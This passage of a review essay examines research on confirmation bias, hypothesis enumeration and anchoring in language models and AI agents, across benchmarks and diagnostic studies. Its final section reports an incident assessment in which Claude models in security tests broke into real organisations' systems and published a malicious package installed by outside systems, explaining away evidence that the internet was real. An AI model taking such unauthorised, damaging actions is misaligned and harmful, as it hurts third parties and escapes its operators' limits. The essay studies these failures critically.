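Dual-Goal's benefit was also narrower than its average gain suggests. About 70 percent of its gain in the reasoning models came from the three rules about positive and negative numbers, where success rose from 14 to 72 percent. Average success fell slightly on rules about properties such as being prime or a cube. Think-in-Opposites raised average success on every kind of rule.

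### Making the habit last

A prompt helps only when someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train the same behavior into the models. They recorded the tests a model chose under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, along with the reasoning behind them. Then they used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to respond the same way to the ordinary instructions. The 72,000 training examples came from different rules than the 80 test episodes and included tests from episodes where the model never found the rule.

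| Model | Source of the training examples | Success (%) | Ratio of negative to positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No extra training | 21 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, thinking in opposites | 35 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary instructions | 44 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, thinking in opposites | 59 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | No extra training | 41 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, thinking in opposites | 64 | 0.33 |

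Qwen3-32B did about as well after this training as it had with the prompt. The small model's gain from imitating itself could be chance. Imitating the large model's ordinary tests doubled the small model's success with no clear change in its ratio, so it must have learned something besides negative testing, probably some of the large model's better reasoning. Examples of the large model thinking in opposites added another 15 points.

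The researchers then tried the trained models on the Blicket test, a puzzle psychologists designed for children. Some objects in a room turn on a machine, alone or together, and the player has to find out which objects matter and how they combine. Training on number rules raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57 to 77 percent. Prompting the untrained model to think in opposites on the new puzzle raised it to 86 percent. The small model barely improved.

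The pattern reversed on competition mathematics, where the models had up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. The small model that had learned from its own tests eventually solved 60 percent of the AIME 2025 problems, up from 33 percent before training, and 40 percent of a harder set, up from 30 percent. The large model's gains were small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because it had less room to improve.

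These mathematics results are weaker evidence about confirmation bias than they seem, because somebody else told the model that its answer was wrong, so it didn't need to look for counterevidence. The study also didn't include a model trained on its own *ordinary* tests as a control, so extra practice at long conversations could explain part of the improvement.

### Guessing a category from examples

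*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words. The player sees three items, such as a bat, a bird and a tarsier, and has to find the hidden category they belong to, such as "animal". The benchmark uses WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories, to choose starting items from a narrow part of the hidden category. The player's first guess therefore tends to be too narrow, as in Wason's puzzle, and only negative tests can refute it. In each of up to 20 turns, the player either tests three new items or guesses the category. A second copy of the model that is playing judges the tests and guesses.

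Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 percent of them and GPT-OSS-120B won 68 percent, while the best model without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41 percent. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano won only 12 percent.

Models that ran more negative tests usually did better in this study, as Jhaveri and colleagues also found. According to the statistical analysis, a typical model would win about 88 percent of games if it ran only negative tests and about 10 percent if it ran only positive ones. Some of this difference is probably due to how hard the games were. Models won least often and relied most on positive tests when the hidden category was "artifact", and the analysis didn't adjust for the category.

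The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that most of the stronger models with built-in reasoning ran a far smaller share of positive tests (27 percent for GPT-5.2-Chat) than the models without it (66 to 82 percent). But they compared different models, which also differ in size and training, while the Qwen3 comparison switched reasoning on and off in the same model. They also classified tests by the player's intent, so a triple that accidentally violated the guessed rule wouldn't count as negative. Neither study establishes how training affects the choice of tests.

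The researchers also had GPT-5-Mini compare the player's current hypothesis with the hidden category at every test. For nearly all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow more than half the time. Lost games contained more hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the hidden category, so negative testing wasn't the only way to make progress in those games. The stronger models sometimes showed the opposite of premature commitment, reaching the hidden category but losing because they dropped it or ran out of turns before guessing it.

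Players in lost games also considered hypotheses about the spelling or sound of the words. GPT-5.2-Chat considered at least one such hypothesis in 92 percent of the games it lost. This may be more a result of failure than a cause, because its wins took fewer than six turns on average, while a lost game lasts all 20 and leaves much more time for last-resort ideas.

In one of those lost games, the hidden category was "artifact" and the starting items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. After tests showed that gears, springs and pulleys fitted and that happiness and freedom didn't, GPT-5.2-Chat guessed "tangible physical objects". This was too broad, and a positive test with three rocks would have refuted it. Later tests showed that a rock, a tree and a river didn't all fit, while a chair, a car and a computer did. The model had already guessed "man-made components of engineered systems",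 but it never guessed man-made things in general. Instead it guessed "contains the letter 'o'", although "chair" and "car" don't contain one, and then "non-living things" and "countable nouns". Nine of its fourteen tests were negative, so the loss wasn't due to a lack of attempts to disprove its guesses.

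## Listing every explanation that fits the data

GPT-5.2-Chat never guessed "man-made things" in that game, so no test could have led it to keep the right category. It is usually hard to measure how often models miss explanations that fit the evidence, because nobody has a complete list of them.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of problems, all small enough for a program to find every valid explanation. In the causal problems, the model is told what changes when each part of a system is disturbed, and proposes diagrams of which parts act directly on which others. If disturbing A changes B and C, and disturbing B changes C, then A may act on C both directly and through B, or only through B. In the block problems, the model is shown a structure from above. Blocks can't float, so each filled square is a stack of one, two or three blocks, and three filled squares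 allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures. In the genetic problems, the model proposes logical formulas that predict a trait in the offspring from the traits of the two parents.

The benchmark scores a model's proposals in three ways:

- validity = valid proposals / all proposals
- uniqueness = different proposals / all proposals
- recovery = different valid proposals / all valid explanations

The model usually gets as many attempts as there are valid explanations, so it could in principle find them all.

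### Ten explanations and ten samples

Suppose exactly ten explanations fit the evidence, and a model answers the question ten times without seeing its earlier answers. If it gives explanation h with probability p(h), the chance that h turns up at least once in N answers is 1 − (1 − p(h))^N. Adding these chances gives the expected number of explanations found:

expected number found = sum over all valid explanations of [ 1 − (1 − p(h))^N ]

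If a model gives each of ten explanations a probability of 0.1, each has a 0.65 chance of appearing in ten answers, and the model finds about 6.5 of them on average. If a second model gives one explanation a probability of 0.9 and splits the other 0.1 evenly among the remaining nine, that explanation will almost certainly appear, but each of the others has only about a 0.11 chance, so the model finds about two in total. Both models have a validity of 100 percent. To find nine of the ten on average, the first model needs about 22 answers and the second about 197.

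Asking a model the same question again in a fresh conversation is therefore a poor way to find other explanations it could offer. A model that could see its earlier answers and never repeated one would need only ten.

### What happened as the sets grew

Chen and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The three strongest found nearly every explanation in the original causal and block problems, so the researchers gave them larger sets. The table shows recovery in percent.

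| Model | Hardest original causal problems | 160 causal diagrams | 27 block structures | 125 block structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 71.2 | 98.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 72.4 | 95.1 | 64.8 |
| Grok 4 | 99.8 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 79.2 |

Validity was at least 99.8 percent throughout. On the largest causal problem, GPT-5 made 160 valid proposals, and about 46 of them were repeats.

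Chen and colleagues attribute the repeats to uneven sampling like that in the example above, but I doubt that this is the whole explanation. Even a uniform sampler with no memory would recover only about 63 percent of a set of 160 and 64 percent of a set of 27. The models mostly did better than that, and far better on the smaller sets. They must have been using their earlier proposals, which the method description says were in the prompt, although it also calls the samples independent. The strong models' repeats therefore look more like failures to keep track of a long list than bad luck in sampling. Uneven sampling better explains the weaker models' results. On the hardest original causal problems, GPT-4o had a validity of 73 percent but recovered only 7 percent of the diagrams.

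In the genetic problems, GPT-5's recovery and validity both fell as the formulas could include more kinds of logical operator. Recovery dropped from 100 to 48 percent and validity from 100 to 65 percent, so many of its misses were wrong answers rather than repeats of right ones.

These problems also count some explanations as different that no cross between parents could tell apart. The benchmark treats "x and y" as the same formula as "y and x", but "x" and "x and (x or y)" count as two, even though they always give the same prediction. With two yes-or-no traits there are four possible pairs of parents, and so only 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of prediction. One problem had a single observation and 40 valid formulas, but one observation leaves just eight patterns. A model that found 23 of the 40 formulas may have missed nothing that further crosses could reveal. (The formulas could still describe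 different mechanisms, which other kinds of experiment might distinguish.)

On that problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 formulas and Grok 4 found 22, and both stopped because they judged their lists sufficient. GPT-4o found nine and claimed to have covered all the possibilities. This is premature closure in the ordinary sense, but the evidence comes from one problem and a keyword search of the models' explanations.

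The HypoSpace researchers also used real data on six yeast genes that Costanzo and colleagues published in 2016. The data covered yeast missing one gene or certain pairs of genes. The researchers reduced each result to whether the yeast survived, then listed the logical rules that fitted. Fewer rules fitted as they added pairs. One pair whose loss killed the yeast eliminated far more rules than the others, so Platt would have recommended testing it first.

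The results for the strongest models don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that models show the same collapse on the yeast data. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every rule, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 86 percent. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 proposed no valid rule at all, so they failed to fit the evidence, which is different from failing to consider alternatives. All the scores are multiples of one seventh, so the final set probably contained only seven rules. That is too few to show whether the strong models would repeat themselves on a large real problem.

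How much a missing explanation matters depends on how probable it is. If the 160 causal diagrams were equally probable before the observations, they are equally probable afterwards, because each predicts the observations with certainty. The diagrams on GPT-5's list would then have a total probability of 71 percent, and the catch-all should get the other 29 percent. In practice, some explanations are much more plausible than others, and a doctor who leaves out a disease with a one in a million chance has not committed too early. Recovery counts every omission equally, however plausible the missing explanation is.

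### Too simple, or not simple enough?

On the hardest genetic problems, the models found almost none of the formulas with four or five operators. At least 96 percent of every model's valid proposals had three or fewer. This looks like a strong preference for simple explanations, but *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) found nearly the opposite.

The problems use invented categories such as "dalpist" and "gergit", arranged in a tree. In one problem, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The best explanation is the single hypothesis that all dalpists are rainy. A model could also explain the same observations with three hypotheses: rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy, and Jerry is rainy.

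Sun and Saparov check whether an answer explains every observation and whether it matches the simplest set of hypotheses exactly. For answers that explain everything, they also calculate a quality score:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest set

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in a proof of an observation. In an example with real animals, the simplest set has three hypotheses with three uses each, so the average is 3. A rival answer has five hypotheses with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses, so its average is 2 and its quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

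All the models scored above 80 percent when one hypothesis was enough and the tree had a single level. Problems that needed several hypotheses were harder. On these, accuracy fell from above 80 percent with one level to below 50 percent with two for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hypotheses required rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. The number of background facts also rose, from 9 to 14, so the drop can't be attributed to the extra hypotheses alone. GPT-5.4 and o3, which Sun and Saparov added in a later version, beat Llama 3 70B but still explained all the observations much more often than they found the simplest set of hypotheses.

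The hypotheses in these problems are all true together, like asthma and pneumonia in one patient, so a model that misses one hasn't left out a competing explanation. The most common error was adding unnecessary hypotheses. In one answer, a model correctly wrote that every gomper is rainy and then added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows because dropants are gompers. The answer is therefore not an exact match, but the mistake is harmless.

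The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look because they rest on different measures of simplicity. HypoSpace counts the operators in each formula, while Sun and Saparov count the hypotheses needed to explain everything. "Every dropant is rainy" is as short as "every gomper is rainy" but explains less. A model biased toward short statements, regardless of how much each one explains, would produce both results.

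### Scoring a set without an answer key

Outside such small worlds, nobody can list every valid explanation. Most tests of abduction use a single reference answer instead. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores a set of hypotheses by their predictions, so each hypothesis must be a rule that turns an input into a prediction. "Consistency" is whether a hypothesis reproduces the observations, "generalizability" is the share of other inputs for which it predicts anything, and "diversity" is how much the predictions of the consistent hypotheses differ.

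In one of the paper's examples, the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1, and the paper gives three rules that fit. The table shows what each rule predicts for three new inputs, chosen here for illustration.

| Rule | Input 0 | Input 5 | Input 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the digits | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Divide the number by itself | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Always give 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the number by itself has a generalizability of 2/3, and the other two rules score 1. One measure of diversity is the average number of different predictions per input, which is 2 here because every input has two. The other measure is the share of a pair of rules' combined predictions that the two don't have in common, averaged over all pairs. That share is 1/3 for the last two rules and 1 for each of the other pairs, so the average is 0.78. The table also shows which experiment to run. Testing input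 5 would distinguish reversing the digits from the other two rules, and only input 0 could distinguish those two from each other.

He et al. gave nine models 1,500 problems, each with at most four observations. Models were shown their earlier hypotheses and asked for another that fit the observations but differed from those. A run stopped after three failures, which included unusable code, inconsistency with the observations and too much overlap with earlier predictions. Of the 50,340 hypotheses, 17,835 were consistent with the observations. If all 13,500 runs ended with three failures, at most about 9,800 hypotheses were both consistent and new, fewer than one per run. The best models, o1 and o4-mini, did much better than that average, but all nine models are now old.

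Tests with a single reference answer reject about 80 percent of equally plausible hypotheses, according to an estimate by He and colleagues. A rule that fits two observations but fails on a hidden third is false, and a test of whether the model found the truth should reject it. But the model couldn't have known that from the first two, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it reasoned.

GEAR has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how plausible a hypothesis is. The rule "Give 1 for the numbers seen so far and 7 for everything else" is consistent with the data, predicts something for every input and disagrees with all three rules in the table, so it would score very well. Hypotheses with higher scores were somewhat more likely to pass hidden tests, but this advantage shrank as the number of tests grew. A set of very different hypotheses is useful only if some of them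 have a reasonable prior probability.

### Unable to think of a rival, or not in the habit?

A model may leave out an explanation because it can't conceive of it, or because it rarely says it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by giving a model a short list of numbers and a rule, such as "divisible by 3". Qwen2.5-72B made no mistakes when asked about each number in turn, but when asked to list all the numbers that fitted, it left out some it could judge correctly and scored 0.79, where 1 is a perfect list. Models reviewing a finished list also noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones, so asking a model to check its own list of explanations may not help much.

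The models in those tests answered without reasoning first. On a similar task with words, reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. That suggests a model can often overcome the problem by going through the candidates one at a time, but only if it has the candidates or a rule for generating them, and a doctor facing an unfamiliar illness has neither.

A model can also assign some probability to rare answers but almost never produce them. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state. The model ranked all the valid continuations above the invalid ones, so a sampler given only the number of valid continuations at each step could choose among them with equal probability and produce every state without errors. Ordinary sampling methods did worse. In open-ended writing, the ranking mixed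 valid and invalid continuations, and raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, let in more nonsense along with the rare good answers. Similarly, on HypoSpace's hardest genetic problems, neither a higher temperature nor three times as many attempts reliably improved recovery.

Asking for a particular kind of explanation worked a little better. When HypoSpace requested formulas with an exact number of operators, Grok 4 found 17 percent of the complex ones, up from none, and three other models found a few. These models could produce complex formulas but hadn't been searching for them. But overall recovery fell for three of the seven models, and DeepSeek R1's dropped from 26 to 6 percent. HypoSpace also divided the attempts by the number of valid formulas of each length, which a real investigator wouldn't know.

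A simpler remedy is to ask for several different answers at once. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that this gave more variety than independent samples, at comparable quality, as did asking for answers one by one with the earlier ones in view. (Training can help too. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), models that learned to give several diagnoses produced nearly twice as many different ones.)

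In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got still more variety by having a model list the options for each decision in a task, such as the setting of a story, and letting a random number generator choose. With Claude Opus 4.8, this gave the equivalent of about 10.6 distinct responses to open-ended chat questions, compared with 5.3 when the model made the "random" choice itself and kept picking the same few options. For explanations, the listing is the useful part, since nobody should choose a diagnosis at random.

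None of these prompting studies tested whether the extra answers included the true explanation of anything. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for all possible answers gave the widest coverage but the lowest average quality. The wider coverage is worth the lower quality when a quick test can eliminate the bad candidates, as with the failing website, but less so when each candidate means another biopsy.

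## Agents investigating laboratory problems and cloud failures

Finding a hidden cause in a laboratory or a data centre requires all the steps of abduction. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) followed agents through this process in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly require following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others require inferring something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contains or which molecule produced a set of spectra.

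The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the logs as hypothesis, evidence, test, judgment, update or commitment, and link related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted. They then searched the linked steps for good and bad patterns.

Agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the logs, never updated a belief in 71 percent, and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in only 26 percent. The table shows the percentage of each model's logs that contained each pattern.

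| Pattern in the log | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that the agent never used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| No revised hypothesis anywhere | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| A commitment to an untested hypothesis | 5 | 10 | 11 |

(A passage in the paper's appendix gives much lower rates of revision, 4 percent for Claude and 1 percent for GPT-4o, but the figures in the table fit the overall 26 percent.)

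The 68 percent figure is less serious than it sounds, because a log counts if even one result went unused. If an agent overlooked one result in twenty at random, 64 percent of logs with twenty results would qualify. The labelling rules also counted every tool output as evidence, including lists of files. That may be why the rate was highest in the procedural tasks (82 percent) and lowest in the tasks that depended most on hypotheses (60 percent).

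The 71 percent is also hard to interpret because it covers both successful and failed investigations, and an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The patterns in the last two rows of the table are closer to premature commitment in the strict sense, and they were much less common.

### Six hydrogens or three

In one log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It suspected a compound with an isopropyl group, which contains two identical methyl groups of three hydrogens each. To test this, it simulated the compound's NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogens of each kind a molecule has. The simulated spectrum had a signal from the six methyl hydrogens. The measured spectrum had a signal in almost the same place, but from only three hydrogens.

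The model interpreted the result correctly, writing "So this isn't isopropyl ester" and noting that the data pointed to a single methyl group. It still submitted the isopropyl ester, explaining that "Simulations are approximations and can have errors". A simulator may slightly misplace a signal, but the count of six hydrogens follows from the structure. The model also cited a signal split into four as support for its answer, although that pattern suggests three neighbouring hydrogens rather than six.

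Here the model chose a good test and interpreted the result correctly. It went wrong only when it committed to an answer. It had to submit some molecule and may not have had a better candidate, but that doesn't justify explaining away the contradiction.

In another log, the same model requested a list of molecules with the correct chemical formula and got twenty, including the answer. It wrote that it was looking back at the list, but the next molecule it tested wasn't on it, because it has two fewer carbon atoms than the formula requires.

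### Missing links in the labels

The way the logs were labelled raises the most striking rates, those of unused evidence and unrevised beliefs. A result counted as unused if the labelling model didn't link it to a later judgment. The model was told to leave out a link when uncertain, and it read the logs in overlapping windows of twenty messages, so it could easily miss a connection between distant steps.

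Three experts checked 25 logs and agreed with the model on 95.7 percent of items. They judged whether the labels and links they were shown were correct, so we can infer little from their agreement about how many links were missing.

An agent can use a result without writing that it did so, but one experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues avoids this problem. They copied steps from an earlier run into a new agent's history, as if the agent had taken those steps itself, and let it continue. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. When the copied steps made up nearly all of a failed run, the success rate fell to 12 percent or less on identifying ions and molecules but stayed at 40 percent or higher on the machine-learning tasks.

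This looks like anchoring on earlier mistakes, much as Laban and Hayashi found in staged conversations. Another possible cause in the ion task is that the new agent had less of a limited sample left to test, because the software had used some of it to repeat the failed run's experiments.

### The model and the framework around it

A framework is the program that connects a model to its tools, passing on requests and returning results. Ríos-García and colleagues compared ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as one stream of text, with a framework in which the model sends its requests in a structured format. To compare the framework's influence with the model's, they measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions and used the results to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in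 success, the task's domain and scope for 30.1 percent, and the framework for 1.5 percent.

The researchers conclude that better frameworks can't repair the reasoning and that developers will probably have to change how they train models. The result supports this less strongly than the percentages suggest. Both frameworks run the same simple loop, while the models differ greatly in ability and GPT-4o is a year older than the other two. Testing three similar models in very different frameworks might have produced the opposite result. The percentages also concern task success rather than reasoning. The step labels cover only ReAct, so they can't show whether another framework would change how often agents revise their hypotheses.

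### Taking the evidence away

Changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test than reading the log. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Their test used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with a data file that the agent could analyse.

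One question is which gene identified a type of blood-vessel cell in human tendon, and the answer is PECAM1. The researchers made three altered versions of the data file. The first only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed some labels, which should not change the answer. The second deleted PECAM1, so the data no longer supported any answer. The third swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, so the data supported PAX7 instead.

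The agents chose PECAM1 in all 16 runs with the original file, and again in all 16 runs after the researchers had deleted the gene. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing but still picked it as "the only option left". After the swap, the agents switched to PAX7 in five runs and kept PECAM1 in eleven.

Zhang and Li summarize such results with a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. It counts a correct answer only if the agent changes that answer or says the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and gives a different answer when the evidence supports one. All figures in the table are percentages.

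| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The harmless edits changed answers no more often than rerunning an agent did, so random variation can't explain these numbers. The three Claude models together had 95 percent accuracy but only 41 percent evidence-grounded accuracy.

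Keeping an answer against reversed data can be reasonable, though. Suppose a biologist assigns a prior probability of 0.99 to PECAM1 being the marker and 0.001 to PAX7. The swapped pattern has a likelihood of 0.9 if PAX7 is the marker. If PECAM1 is the marker, the likelihood is still 0.01, because somebody may have mislabelled the file. PECAM1 therefore remains eleven times as probable as PAX7. In one run with a different gene, Claude Sonnet 5 used this reasoning to argue that a column "looks mis-annotated", and it was right that something was wrong with the file.

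But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67 percent versus 61 percent).

Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions with a meaningless code. The Claude models' accuracy without the data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to guessing, while their accuracy with the data hardly changed. The models followed reversed evidence in 93 percent of runs, up from 58 percent. So they could analyse the data well enough, and prior knowledge was the main reason they had not followed it.

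As in the medical exams, the format forced agents to give an answer. In 35 percent of runs with missing evidence, the Claude models said that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but they usually gave the original answer anyway. After the researchers added the option "The provided data are insufficient", the models chose it in 57 percent of runs with missing evidence and never when the data were intact. Much of the apparent stubbornness therefore came from having no way to abstain. The option helped less when the evidence was reversed, because the data then supported a different answer from the one the models expected.

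### Anchoring in failing cloud systems

Prior knowledge is less of a distraction when an agent has to diagnose a particular company's servers. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models on simulated investigations of faults in two online services. Each model received alerts from the failing system, along with either a map of how its parts depended on one another or tools to explore that map. The model then had to rank the three most likely causes. At best, these included the right cause, with both its location and type correct, 36 percent of the time on one service and 9 percent on the other.

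GPT-5 read about 3,000 of the logs and looked for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. One was anchoring, which Riddell and colleagues define as when a model "fixates prematurely on one hypothesis and neglects exploration of alternatives". The label applied if a model had an opportunity to explore but considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. It also applied if a model didn't follow through on a plan, for example by saying it should check three services and then checking only one.

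A chart shows how often this happened, but there is no overall number. Failures of this general kind, which also include contradictions and invalid inferences, were more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models.

The four failures most clearly linked to wrong diagnoses were anchoring, failing to update a belief, repeating earlier steps and choosing evidence arbitrarily. When one of these was present, the model's accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45 percent lower in relative terms, than when that failure was absent.

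This doesn't show that anchoring caused the mistakes. Weaker models may both anchor more and know less, and a confusing fault may lead to both a poor search and a wrong answer. The label also depends heavily on GPT-5's judgment. Every answer had to list three causes, so GPT-5 had to decide whether the alternatives were reasonable and whether the model had explored them properly. Its instructions mention the true cause as context, so it apparently knew the right answer, which may have made it too quick to label failed investigations as anchored. The two authors who checked a sample of 30 logs agreed closely on the labels, but their agreement doesn't rule out this bias if they also knew the true cause.

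Giving the models tools to investigate step by step didn't reliably help. The models, especially the smaller ones, often did as well or better when they received all the information at once and answered directly. More chances to look for alternatives are of little use if a model lacks the knowledge to guide its search.

### Separate analysts for driverless trucks

Engineers at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless mining trucks, and their academic colleagues first tried using one agent to investigate software failures. The agent readily adopted causes suggested by the person who had reported the incident and settled too quickly on the first plausible explanation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this by dividing the work.

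First, the system separates what the reporter observed from what the reporter thinks caused it, and builds a timeline from the truck's recording. Four analysts then work in separate sessions. One reconstructs chains of causes, one looks for less obvious alternatives, one traces the code, and one checks recent changes to the software. If the reporter suggested a cause, a fifth analyst looks for evidence for and against it. For each hypothesis, the analysts must give evidence against it or state that they found none. The system then merges similar hypotheses and ranks them, partly by how many analysts reached each one.

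The researchers compared this with a single agent on 12 past incidents. Both used Claude Sonnet 5, the same tools and the same version of the code, from before the fix.

| | Separate analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct file in the top three hypotheses | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Correct file in the first hypothesis | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Correct function in the top three hypotheses | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
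| Typical cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

One incident shows how the division can help. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs drove onto the edge. The reporter had noticed that the truck briefly exceeded the limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed this theory and were wrong. An analyst that knew about the excess speed, but not about the reporter's theory, found that the excess speed had switched off the search for dangerous terrain, so the truck did not detect the edge.

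However, the system ranked the correct explanation third because only one analyst had reached it. The analysts also all ran on the same model and started from the same timeline, so they could easily share a mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

In another incident, only the analyst assigned to the reporter's theory found an explanation that both human experts considered fully correct, so discarding that theory would have been a mistake.

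The separate analysts came closer to the faulty code in four incidents, the single agent did so in two, and they tied in six. If the two approaches were equally good, six untied incidents would split at least this unevenly about 69 percent of the time. An explanation can also be wrong even when it identifies the right file. Two experts rated the separate analysts' explanations but not the single agent's. One expert accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, and the other did so in four.

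Separation probably helped in the ramp incident, but the study can't show that it helps in general. The system also did far more work than the single agent, which could explain its small advantage. Seegers and colleagues didn't compare the system with the pooled hypotheses from eight or nine runs of the single agent, which would have cost about the same.

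## Models that took real computer systems for a simulation

The single agent in the truck study took its wrong theory from the incident reporter, but in several cybersecurity tests the instructions supplied the wrong theory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the instructions told the company's Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had in fact connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems.

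Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its target shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did the same after accidentally making its target unreachable.

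### Signs of a simulation and signs of the real internet

The models had good reason to think at first that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Their instructions said so, and designers of such exercises often add realistic details, so a website that looked real was only weak evidence that it was real. But the models then found a great deal of evidence that they were on the real internet. The table shows how two of them interpreted what they found.

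| Model | What it found | How its reasoning interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Many real internet domains | "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" |
| Mythos 5 | Protection against bots on PyPI's sign-up page | "smells like the REAL internet", then, one step later, a simulation after all |
| Mythos 5 | A system date in 2026 | Proof that somebody had staged the environment |
| Mythos 5 | Security scanners installing its package | Scripted actors in the exercise |
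| Research model | Genuine security certificates | A sign of the real internet |
| Research model | A missing public file store and implausibly fast replies | Signs of a simulation |

The clearest mistake is treating a 2026 date as evidence against a real system, since a real computer in 2026 would show that date. An elaborate simulation is harder to refute, because a good enough copy of the internet would look exactly like the internet. But its prior probability is low, since somebody would have had to build that copy for a single exercise.

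Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system by showing fresh copies of the model each output from the incident on its own. The copies took 79 percent of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly took the output as evidence of a real system for only 1 percent of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation for 72 percent and did not address whether the system was real for the other 27 percent.

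This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, while the original model was working on its task and could ignore it. The copies also hadn't read the instruction about internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to lean towards "simulated". The research model allows a fairer comparison, because it used about 50,000 tokens deliberately testing whether its internet was real. It counted 31 percent of its observations as signs of a real system, while fresh copies counted 66 percent. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75 percent of the time.

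Anthropic also paused Mythos 5's run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, the figure was about 15 percent, and it later fell to almost zero, although signs of the real internet kept arriving. It then jumped to about 40 percent when the software condensed the long history into a summary, though an earlier summary had been followed by a fall. Summaries add no outside evidence, so something other than the evidence was affecting the answers. (The levels themselves deserve little trust. In another experiment, a similar question at nearly the same early point got that acknowledgement only about 10 percent of the time.)

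### Trust, bias or indifference

Anthropic at first leaned toward the view that the models had reasonably trusted an explicit instruction. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) calls their belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable. That seems right for the beginning of each run.

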